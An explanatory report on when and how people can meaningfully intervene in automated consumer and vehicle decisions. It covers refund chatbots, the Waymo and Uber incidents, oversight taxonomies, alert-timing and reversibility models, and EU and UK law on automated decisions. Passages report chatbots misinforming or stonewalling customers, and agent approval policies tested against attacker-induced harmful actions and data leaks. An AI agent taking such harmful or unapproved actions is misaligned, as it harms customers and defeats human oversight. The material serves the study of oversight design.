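# Human intervention in automated consumer and vehicle decisions: what makes it meaningful and when it must happen

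## Automated decisions, and the points at which a person can step in

Human intervention in an automated decision is an act by which a person stops, changes or reverses something that software has decided. Human oversight is broader. It is the standing arrangement by which people monitor an automated system and can intervene in it. Delivery apps and retailers use software to answer refund claims, lenders use it to score borrowers, and dispute bodies use it to help settle complaints. In some cars, an automated driving system (ADS) decides when to brake and when to pull out. An ADS is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions. Legislators have often promised that a person can step in, sometimes before a decision has affected anyone and sometimes only afterwards.

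A customer of the delivery service Bolt Food paid for eclairs that never arrived. According to the blog That Privacy Guy, which gives only the customer's account, the support chatbot acknowledged the missing item, offered nothing and closed the case. A second refusal followed in almost the same words, under a human-sounding name. The complaint was eventually resolved, but the customer never learned whether a person had resolved it.

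The other case comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. They were, but the worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

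### Before, during and after

An automated decision takes effect when it first changes someone's situation, such as when a bank blocks a payment or a car pulls away. A person can step in before that moment, while the system is carrying out the decision, or afterwards.

| Point of intervention | Refund claim | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | Staff set the rules and amounts that the software may apply, or approve each refusal before it goes out | Someone sets limits on how the car may behave, or a driver confirms a manoeuvre |
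| During | Staff correct the answer while the customer is still in the conversation | A driver brakes or takes the wheel |
| After | Review of the refusal, a late refund, damages | Compensation, investigation, a recall |

The middle row is nearly empty for the refund claim because a refusal takes effect more or less when the customer reads it. To prevent a wrong refusal, the company has to act before sending the message. After that, it can only repair the damage. Driving is a series of small decisions, and a person can still correct many of them while the car carries them out.

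Whether an intervention counts as early or late depends on which decision one has in mind, because a step taken after one decision may also come before the next. In December 2025, after Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses, the company notified the US road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Such a recall cannot undo what a car did at an earlier bus, but it sets new limits on what the cars do at the next one.

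### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually sort these arrangements into "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but use the terms inconsistently. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that people use "in the loop" for both a worker who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux keep both terms but define them by what the person's action causes.

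They define a person as in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. This role is constitutive, and they compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without that person, who can still prevent, modify or override a decision. This role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch.

For a designer this comes down to asking what happens when the person does nothing. If the case waits, there is a gate. If the system goes ahead, there is at most a switch. Baum and Laux take their example from a well-known scale of automation on which two neighbouring steps look much alike. At one, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves; at the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. The scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority. Baum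 and Laux see a change of kind, and they seem right, since an absent or distracted person blocks everything under the approval rule and nothing under the veto rule. (The NTSB's account of the Austin stop leaves open which role the remote worker had, because it does not state what the car would have done without a reply.)

The labels apply to individual decisions rather than to the machine as a whole. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is a gate for the lane change and a switch for the route. The driver has no role during emergency braking, but may have one beforehand if the manufacturer lets people adjust how sensitive the brakes are.

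This brings in time, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of being on the loop:

- *Synchronous*: the person watches the system and can intervene before a particular decision takes effect.
- *Asynchronous*: the person reviews logs or samples periodically and changes how the system will behave in future.
- *Anticipatory*: the person sets the boundaries in advance and revises them in the light of experience.

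Human control is synchronous if it can still change the individual decision, however much time has passed. If a company holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them only after someone has checked the batch, the checking is synchronous. Asynchronous and anticipatory control change only the process that produces the decisions.

The scheme has no obvious place for appeals, in which someone reverses a single decision after it has taken effect, although this is the arrangement consumers most often depend on. An appeal is neither a live correction nor an adjustment of future behaviour, so it needs its own place in the "after" row.

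In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses to have "a human in the loop" who actively checks that the AI agent makes correct decisions. But its worked example on refunds describes what Baum and Laux would call asynchronous control from on the loop. In the example, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review exchanges with customers and quickly refine the prompts and workflows if the agent is overlooking, say, an extended returns policy. This protects later customers, but a customer who has already been wrongly refused a refund still has to complain unless the business goes back and corrects the case.

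Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, instead classify systems by how much the person's answer can change. Borrowing from computability theory, they model the system as a program that consults an outside source at certain points. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to halt everything does not count. In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries, so the person can only let the machine run or stop it. In endpoint action, there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In involved interaction, there are several, possibly without limit, and the person and the machine work back and forth. Their example is a route planner, which can present one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver from the first question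 of where and when to travel.

The two schemes divide roles differently. If every refusal of a refund needs a clerk's approval, and the clerk can only approve the refusal or hold it back, the clerk can stop a wrong refusal but cannot grant the refund. This clerk is a gate in Baum and Laux's scheme and a trivial monitor in that of Chiodo and colleagues.

They also disagree about what protects people best. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each real question shows the person part of what the machine is doing, though they concede that this makes it harder to trace who caused a bad outcome. Baum and Laux worry that a person who helps to run a process loses the distance needed to judge it. They think a well-prepared person who can stop the system may protect people better than a perfunctory approval step. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither paper measures outcomes.

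### Present, but overseeing nothing

If a clerk must click "approve" on every case and does so without judging it, the outcomes are the same as if the software had decided alone. An intervention is meaningful only when the person has the information, time, ability and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. A decision made without meaningful human involvement is solely automated, even if a person's name is on it.

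One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if staff accept a recommendation mainly because a system produced it. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that they are running an automated system.

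The EDPS's own cases show that management and working conditions, as well as bias, can undermine human review. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set volume targets. In Polish job centres, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

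In a car, a person may have too few seconds to step in. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver, the EDPS reports, was watching a television show on her phone. Chiodo and colleagues, drawing on the official investigation, report that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian, and predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left. The driver's first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. That left a driver who relied on the warning practically no chance of preventing the collision, although one watching the road might have braked without it.

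Whether the law allows a person to rubber-stamp automated decisions, approving them without real review, depends partly on how one reads it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux object that a rubber stamp could be enough to avoid this restriction. They prefer Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Chiodo and colleagues read the GDPR more strictly, since European guidance on Article 22 already calls for meaningful oversight, which a rubber stamp does not provide.

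Despite these failures, the EDPS calls real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still review what the system is doing and intervene before the output takes effect. People checking earlier have to guess which cases will arise, and by the time of a later check the harm has been done. This reasoning holds only when a person has enough time to intervene. Emergency braking happens too fast for that, so people can apply their judgement only by setting limits in advance. The EDPS also concedes that real-time intervention can come late, as when police release a suspect whom a system had wrongly selected for arrest and search.

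### The route of a consumer complaint

When nobody has stopped a wrong decision, the consumer usually starts by contacting the trader's customer service or making a formal complaint. If that fails, the next step is often alternative dispute resolution (ADR), in which a body other than a court settles the dispute between the consumer and the trader. The last step is court. In the UK, a new statutory regime for consumer ADR came into force on 6 April 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports. All of these steps belong to the "after" row, and the consumer has to start each one. Human review that happens only if the affected person asks for it is called review on request.

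*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that even a small claim may have to go to a tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told Mr Moffatt, who was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, that he could claim the bereavement discount afterwards. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* reports that he sent in the form with a death certificate and the airline refused. Emails failed to resolve the dispute, according to QLS Proctor, an Australian legal magazine, and he went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him $650.88, which Dentons Data describes as essentially the difference between the two fares. The award covered his loss but could not give him back the choice he would have made with correct information.

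Some consumers never reach a person. Hindustan Times' *‘AI won’* relays a man's complaint, which the paper did not verify, that he spent 20 minutes with a chatbot over an ₹820 refund and found no human to contact. California law has required delivery apps since January 2026 to connect customers to a human agent when automated systems fail them, Moneywise reports. From January 2027, businesses there must also try to put a customer through to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Rules like these bring a person in sooner, but when a customer asks for a human because the software has refused a refund, the person still steps in after the refusal.

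### Who is driving: Levels 2, 3 and 4

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE, contains the driving automation scale usually used to describe a person's role in a car. The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and the rules on intervention mostly concern the levels in between.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, but the driver remains fully responsible. The US regulator, NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system drives, but a person must be available to take over on request. The request is called a transition demand, and the person is called the fallback user. At Level 4 (high automation), the system is responsible for all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions, and nobody has to take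 over. If the system cannot go on, it should bring itself to a safe, stable stop.

SAE defines the levels by the role the design expects each party to play, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who fails to monitor the road is still the driver. A level number shows who should be watching but not whether anyone is, which was the problem in Tempe.

A Level 4 car may have nobody inside, but people elsewhere can still give it remote assistance in the form of information or advice, without steering it. The Austin worker's "No" was remote assistance given before the car moved off. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car struck a student on foot, causing minor injuries. The NTSB records that the remote agent called 911 after the impact and then gave the car directions to the curb.

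## Finding the last moment at which a person can prevent the harm

The remote agent in Santa Monica stepped in only after the impact. Whether a person can step in sooner depends on when the harm begins and how long that person takes to respond. A designer can estimate both before a system goes into use, in four steps:

1. Name the harm. "A wrong decision" is too vague to date, but "the rent payment fails" is not.
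2. Date its first effect.
3. Ask whether anyone can reverse the harm, and at what cost.
4. Subtract the time a person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act.

The last step gives a formula:

*latest useful alert = time of effect − (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act)*

The time of effect in this formula is when the named harm begins, which can be later than when the decision takes effect. A bank's block on an account takes effect at once, but the customer may not miss a payment until days later. A review after the decision can therefore still come before the harm.

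Starting from the harm helps because people often disagree about what "the decision" is. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* draws on five months of fieldwork with an English local authority, whose software read case notes and predicted which older people were at risk of falling. Call-centre staff then phoned those people and assigned each to a prevention service. Members of the project team told one another that the software was not deciding anyone's care, since a person did that on the phone. One practitioner suggested that passing the predictions to the call centre might already be a decision. But if the software wrongly scores someone as low risk, the harm is that nobody calls them, and checks during the phone calls cannot prevent that.

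The four times correspond to stages that the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses to analyse how operators respond in an emergency. It adds a fifth, coordination between teams, which would matter at a bank where one department approves the release of an account and another carries it out. The NRC also treats the time available and the time required as uncertain, so analysts estimate a distribution for each. From these they calculate *P*<sub>t</sub>, the probability that the response takes longer than the time available. A second probability, *P*<sub>c</sub>, covers people who have enough time but still miss a cue, misread the situation, choose wrongly or make a slip. The overall probability of failure is

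*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>c</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>t</sub>)

If a reviewer hypothetically runs out of time in 10% of cases and makes an error in 20% of the rest, the response fails 28% of the time. An alert timed for the average response will come too late for slower ones, but an earlier alert does little to help a reviewer who lacks the right information. The NRC's error rates come largely from settings unlike a complaints desk, but a complaints reviewer can also fail either by running out of time or by making an error despite having enough.

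### Illustration: a blocked account

Suppose a bank's software blocks an account on Monday at 09:00, and the block causes a rent payment to fail on Wednesday at 06:00. The bank has 45 hours to prevent the missed payment. If it puts blocked accounts in a 72-hour review queue, a reviewer may not reach this one until Thursday at 09:00, 27 hours too late.

Even a faster queue must allow time for all four steps. Suppose staff take up to 12 hours to notice a new case, one hour to understand it, one to decide and two to lift the block. The total is 16 hours, so the alert must arrive by Tuesday at 14:00. If the bank offers only review on request, the alert is the customer's own complaint. A customer who discovers the block when a shop declines her card on Tuesday at 18:00 is already four hours late, even if she complains immediately. The bank could have avoided this by telling her about the block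 on Monday morning.

The bank can also suspend the block until someone has reviewed it. The reviewer then does not have to work faster, because the rent can be paid while the case waits in the 72-hour queue. But if the software was right, a thief could empty the account during those three days, and the bank might never recover the money. The bank could reduce both risks by holding only the suspicious deposit, or by letting the usual rent payment through and keeping the rest blocked.

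The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter suspected a fraudulent deposit. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average, long enough for about half of all monthly bills to come due. The CFPB also found that the bank could have taken other steps that would not have harmed customers. According to the consultancy Klaros, the CFPB's order bars the bank from freezing a whole account when a lesser measure, such as a hold on the single item, is available and enough to prevent further fraud.

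The order also required compensation for frozen accounts, but it came in 2022, and *CFPB Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $3.7 Billion* dates the freezes from at least 2011 to October 2016. JD Supra reports that in another 2022 case, a large bank had to compensate people whose unemployment benefits it had frozen because of an inaccurate fraud program. Such payments can cover a late fee, but they arrive far too late to help people pay their rent on time.

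### Illustration: a car at 50 km/h

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If a person takes five seconds to notice a danger, understand it, decide and act, the car has gone about 69 metres before it even begins to brake. (The five seconds are an assumption, and real takeover times vary with the driver and the situation.)

Now suppose a child steps out from behind a van 40 metres ahead. The car reaches that point in 2.9 seconds, so the latest useful alert was about two seconds before the child appeared. No alert could have come that early. A driver who is already watching the road responds faster, but someone who has to be called back to the task, or who is sitting in a control room, cannot approve each braking decision. Human intervention has to come at points where there is more time:

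- *Operating limits.* People decide in advance where, when and how fast the car may drive itself. At 30 km/h, the same five seconds use about 42 metres.
- *Handover.* The system asks the driver to take over while the danger or the end of its operating conditions is still far enough ahead.
- *Questions at a standstill.* If the car stops and waits for an answer, the time of effect waits too.

The third option removes the time limit, but the person can still give a wrong answer. In the Austin school bus case, a longer pause would have helped only if haste had caused the remote worker's mistake. In the NRC's terms, a wrong answer given with enough time counts toward *P*<sub>c</sub>.

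The Tempe crash shows how an engineering decision can reduce the time a driver has to intervene. Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then suppressed braking for one second because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. IEEE Spectrum puts the driver's alert at the start of that second, whereas Chiodo and colleagues put it at the end. Either way, she began to brake only after the car had hit the pedestrian.

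Uber's engineers had far more time to prevent the collision than the safety driver did. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was the company's own estimate, but it suggests that people could have prevented the collision at the design stage, without needing quick reactions.

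### What a later review can put right

Step 3 of the procedure determines how much it matters if human intervention comes too late. Later review is enough when the harm is small, reversible and fully compensated. For example, a customer who waits two days for the price of a missing dessert loses little if the refund arrives. But a person must intervene before an injury, a missed deadline or the loss of a home, because correcting the decision afterward does not restore what was lost.

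Many cases lie in between. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer scale for AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself, such as changing files or bookings). It sorts their actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example |
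|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone | Looking up an order |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that nobody outside has seen changed | Act, then notify | Relabelling an internal file |
| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Charging a card twice |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Blocking an account |
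| Irreversible | Recovery and compensation are impossible | Never act alone | Sending private data to a stranger |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for something to be restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The blocked account fails the third condition once the rent payment bounces, because the landlord then knows that the rent did not arrive, even if the bank restores Monday's balance exactly.

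Undoing a mistake can also cause new damage. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake but also erased anything a colleague had written since. A company that claws back a mistaken refund may likewise cause harm if the customer has already spent the money.

It is also easy to misjudge an action's class. Sufi reviewed a sample from their draft register of agent tools. Only 75 of Sufi's 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class. Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this was not an independent check. The differences partly reflected assumptions about who would see a change and who could reverse it. A company would also have to settle those questions before calling a decision reversible.

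Technical definitions of reversibility may leave out harms that matter to consumers. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if a second action exactly cancels it, and leaves the time spent out of its model because lost time can't be recovered. That is reasonable for judging whether an agent can return to an earlier state. But for someone locked out of a bank account for two weeks, the lost time is a large part of the harm. A reviewer should ask what happened to the person while the decision was in effect, as well as whether the record is now correct.

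### The case for reviewing later

Having a person check every decision first would lose some of the benefits of automation, even if early intervention prevents more harm. Companies automate partly because people are slow and expensive, and sometimes because people make more mistakes. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* gives the example of traffic lights, which many societies accept without a person approving each change. If every refund had to wait for a clerk, customers with valid claims would wait too.

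Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approval requests can also make each check worse, because people get tired and start agreeing out of habit. They recommend batching low-risk actions and stopping for approval before the first step with serious consequences. For a purchase, the request must come before the payment goes out. Shi and DiFranzo also argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it warrants beforehand.

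Waghmare and Sufi's data give some idea of the trade-off between interrupting people and preventing harm. They applied several approval policies to recorded runs of AI agents and counted how many approval requests each would have produced. Across 1,209 harmless runs, a policy that required approval only for the most severe actions produced 1,087 requests, but it caught just 9 of 29 harmful actions that attackers had induced. A second policy, which required approval for any action that changed data, produced 1,895 requests and caught 18. A third also required approval when information would leave the system after the agent had read data. It caught all 29 with only nine more requests than the second.

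A few well-placed requests to a person can add a lot of protection, at least in theory. The third policy's entire gain depended on treating web pages as a possible route for leaks. Nobody actually answered the requests, so the study cannot show whether a person facing about 1.6 of them per run would have judged them carefully.

The case for later review is strongest when mistakes are small and the company finds and corrects them itself. It is weaker when correction depends on the customer, who may not know about the mistake or may decide that a small sum is not worth a complaint. Unreported harm then goes uncompensated, even if it would have been cheap to fix. One faulty rule can also affect many people at once, as the Wells Fargo filter did, and a review team sized for occasional errors then falls behind.

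Outsiders may struggle to tell where in a system's process the checks occur. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found clear information about monitoring records in 37, the placement of checkpoints in only 6 and recovery in only 2. The companies may have controls they do not describe, but a buyer who wants to apply the timing formula will usually have to ask the supplier when an action pauses, who receives the alert and how long the pause lasts.

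### Designing for stopping, resuming and undoing

A person who notices a problem in time still needs a quick way to act on it. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls this property intervenability. A system has it if its interface brings together the means to see what the system is doing, change it temporarily and hand control back. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for changes limited to a period or a single case, and calls a permanent change "reconfiguration".

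His main example is a car parking itself. If a group of small children approaches, the driver can pause the manoeuvre and let it resume once they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, she can take over the steering or tell the system to turn earlier this time. She doesn't have to shut the system down in either case.

An emergency stop is a cruder form of intervention. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off their automatic braking because it reacts when cars cut in from a slip road, and then sometimes forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that briefly interrupts the braking system, which then comes back on automatically and signals that it has done so. People also hesitate to use an emergency stop when restarting is slow and costly, so making it easy to resume may make them more willing to stop.

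Herrmann applies the same idea to decisions about individual cases. At the simplest level, a person rejects a decision and lets the process resume when new information arrives or a deadline passes. Suspending an account block pending review is similar. At higher levels, the person changes the outcome, alters the data or rules for this case, or tests what a change would do. Each level takes more planning, and so probably more time to decide. When there is little time to intervene, a designer should therefore offer a simple pause first and leave the detailed correction for afterwards.

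Several of his requirements would shorten one of the four times in the formula. People need information that helps them decide whether to step in and understand what will happen if they do. The controls must be quick to reach. Everyone affected must be able to see when an intervention begins and ends, and whether the person or the system is in charge. People must also be able to undo a mistaken intervention.

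*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds practical features for software agents. A dry run shows the user what would change before anything happens. A log with an undo button beside each reversible action lets the user reverse it afterwards. If an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, the system should make that clear and offer the best alternative. For the blocked account, a dry run could list the payments due in the next few days, so that the reviewer sees that rent is due before the block takes effect.

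There is little evidence yet on how well this works. Herrmann derived his levels from theory and says he has found isolated features, such as a "party" button on a heating system, but no complete interface of the kind he proposes. Testing one would be hard because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers cannot easily reproduce. He also expects the interface to fail without organisational support, since many employees will reject a system's output only if their managers back them.

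Staff should record each intervention and the reason for it, so the organisation can spot patterns. If reviewers at a bank keep lifting the same kind of block, Herrmann would advise the bank to reconfigure the filter rather than have them keep correcting its decisions one by one.

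## Automated decisions about consumers: what the law requires before and after they take effect

The last moment when a person can usefully step in often differs from the moment the law prescribes, so a designer needs to know both. Suppose a woman applies online at 20:00 on Monday for a €3,000 loan, which she needs by noon on Friday for the deposit on a flat. The lender's software gets a score from a credit agency and refuses her within seconds.

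She does not lose the flat for another 88 hours, so a review could still save it if she has a legal right to one and the lender acts quickly. If the lender needs two days, she must request the review by noon on Wednesday.

### Article 22 of the GDPR: a ban with exceptions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's finances or reliability. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the rule covers Monday's refusal if nobody took a meaningful part in it.

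The word "right" in Article 22 can be read in two ways. The article could let consumers object, so that software may decide alone until someone protests, and a person has to be available only then. Or it could ban decisions by software alone, whether or not anyone complains, so that lenders must involve a person from the start.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) chose the second reading. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, describes Article 22(1) as "a prohibition in principle" that applies even if the individual does not invoke it. Software may then decide alone only in three situations:

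- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

In the contract and consent cases, the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU requires it to include at least the same three. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

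Under Article 22, therefore, if no exception applies, someone at the lender must take a meaningful part in the decision before the lender sends a refusal. If an exception applies, the software may refuse the loan on its own, and the lender must provide human intervention only if the applicant asks for it.

Much depends on the word "necessary". A lender with thousands of applications a day can argue that it could not answer them without software. That argument is weaker for a lender whose staff could easily check each refusal, because automation would then be only convenient.

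Even when the applicant is entitled to a review, Article 22 does not suspend the refusal during the review, and it sets no deadline of its own. Article 12, the GDPR's general rule on requests, requires controllers to report what they have done without undue delay and within a month at most, or up to three months for complex or numerous requests. A lender that took the full month would answer more than three weeks after the applicant had lost the flat.

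### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A refused loan usually involves at least two companies, and each can claim that the other made the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lenders made the decisions.

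The CJEU rejected this defence. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which was plainly automated. The calculation also had a significant effect, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

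The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender would have to give her one but generally could not, because it does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

The CJEU ruling treats the calculation of the applicant's credit score, rather than the lender's refusal, as the automated decision. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. If an exception covers the score, the applicant can ask the agency for human intervention. Otherwise, a person at the agency must take a meaningful part in the scoring before the lender receives the score. The agency has these duties even if a bank clerk simply follows the score.

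Most people discover that a credit score mattered when a lender turns them down, so they usually ask for human intervention after the decision. Correcting the score does not reverse the refusal. The credit agency might recalculate it within days, but only the lender can reopen the application. A consumer who needs the money urgently may therefore need a person at the agency to review the score, and then a person at the lender to review the application.

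The ruling treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how the banks used it, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. If lenders weighed the same score seriously against income and other evidence, it might not count as a decision. An agency's legal duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores, which it may know little about. An agency would be wise to ask how often lenders approve people with low scores.

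The Court did not outlaw credit scoring. According to the National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, the Court left the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

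Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit* reports that in a later credit case, C-203/22, the Court required in February 2025 an explanation that lets people understand and challenge an automated credit assessment. Such an explanation makes human intervention more useful. An applicant who knows that an old, settled debt lowered her score can send the reviewer proof of payment instead of guessing what to dispute.

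### The UK: from prohibition to safeguards

Different rules apply if the applicant lives in Leeds. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), with Articles 22A to 22D. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, confirms in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

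Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A lender that wants to avoid this classification has to involve a person before it sends a refusal. If a person reviews the refusal only afterwards, the decision remains solely automated, however careful the review is.

Anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. If a low score practically settles the outcome of a loan application, the lender will find it harder to argue that a loan officer made a difference. The ICO has guidance on what counts as meaningful involvement.

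The bigger change is to decisions made without human involvement. Under the EU rule, the lender needs one of the three exceptions to make such a decision. The UK government's guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes the new system as a "more permissive framework", in which organisations may make these decisions in more circumstances if they provide safeguards. Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

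Under Article 22B, decisions that use sensitive data still need explicit consent. Without it, they must be justified by a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Software also may not decide alone if the organisation relies on the Act's new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. An ordinary refusal based on income and repayment history is unlikely to fall under either restriction. The lender may therefore let its software refuse the applicant and provide human intervention afterwards.

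Article 22C sets no time limit for that person and does not suspend the refusal. But Article 22D lets the government, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on "how and when" the safeguards must operate. A minister could use this power to require lenders to review refusals within, say, two working days. The government can also specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Act is stricter about timing in one part of its law enforcement rules. An authority may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security, but only if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The authority must do this without being asked, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan has to request a review, and Article 22C does not specify how quickly the lender must respond.

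The UK approach lets lenders give fast answers without proving that automation was necessary. Its weakness is that the protection now depends largely on the applicant asking for it. It is less clear whether the applicant can also demand human intervention from a credit agency. The CJEU decided SCHUFA after Brexit, so the judgment does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* also gives "decision" a broad meaning, so UK agencies cannot safely assume that their scores fall outside the rules.

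### Consumer credit: review even if a person took part

EU lawmakers have since written a separate rule for loans. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the second Consumer Credit Directive, covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" schemes, but not mortgages, which have their own directive. The lawmakers justified human intervention on the grounds that a credit score can determine access to housing, electricity and telephone services as well as to money.

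Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be based "solely" on that processing. If a loan officer studies the score, telephones the applicant and then refuses her, Article 22 may no longer apply, but Article 18(8) still does. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 18(8) by having a clerk approve each refusal.

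The final text published by the Council of the EU defines human intervention as the applicant's rights to obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, put her own view to the lender, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. Under Article 18(9), a lender must tell the applicant without delay that it has rejected her application. Where relevant, it must also tell her that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the outcome.

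In our example, that notice should reach her on Monday evening, leaving most of the 88 hours for a review, but the directive sets no deadline for the review. The preamble adds that a review need not lead to a loan. That is sensible, since the applicant may be unable to afford one, but it makes the number of reviews that end in a loan a poor measure of review quality.

The directive does not suspend the refusal either, and suspending it would achieve little because the applicant would still have no money. She needs a fast review, or a provisional loan while someone checks the decision. Article 18(6) makes a provisional loan difficult, because a lender may provide credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay.

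An automated approval can also do harm by giving someone a debt they cannot afford, and that borrower is unlikely to ask for a review of the approval. Once the contract is signed, Article 18(7) prohibits the lender from cancelling it to the borrower's detriment because the assessment was faulty, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. The borrower can withdraw within 14 days but must then repay the money. A lender that wants a person to catch unaffordable loans should therefore have that person review them before the contract is signed.

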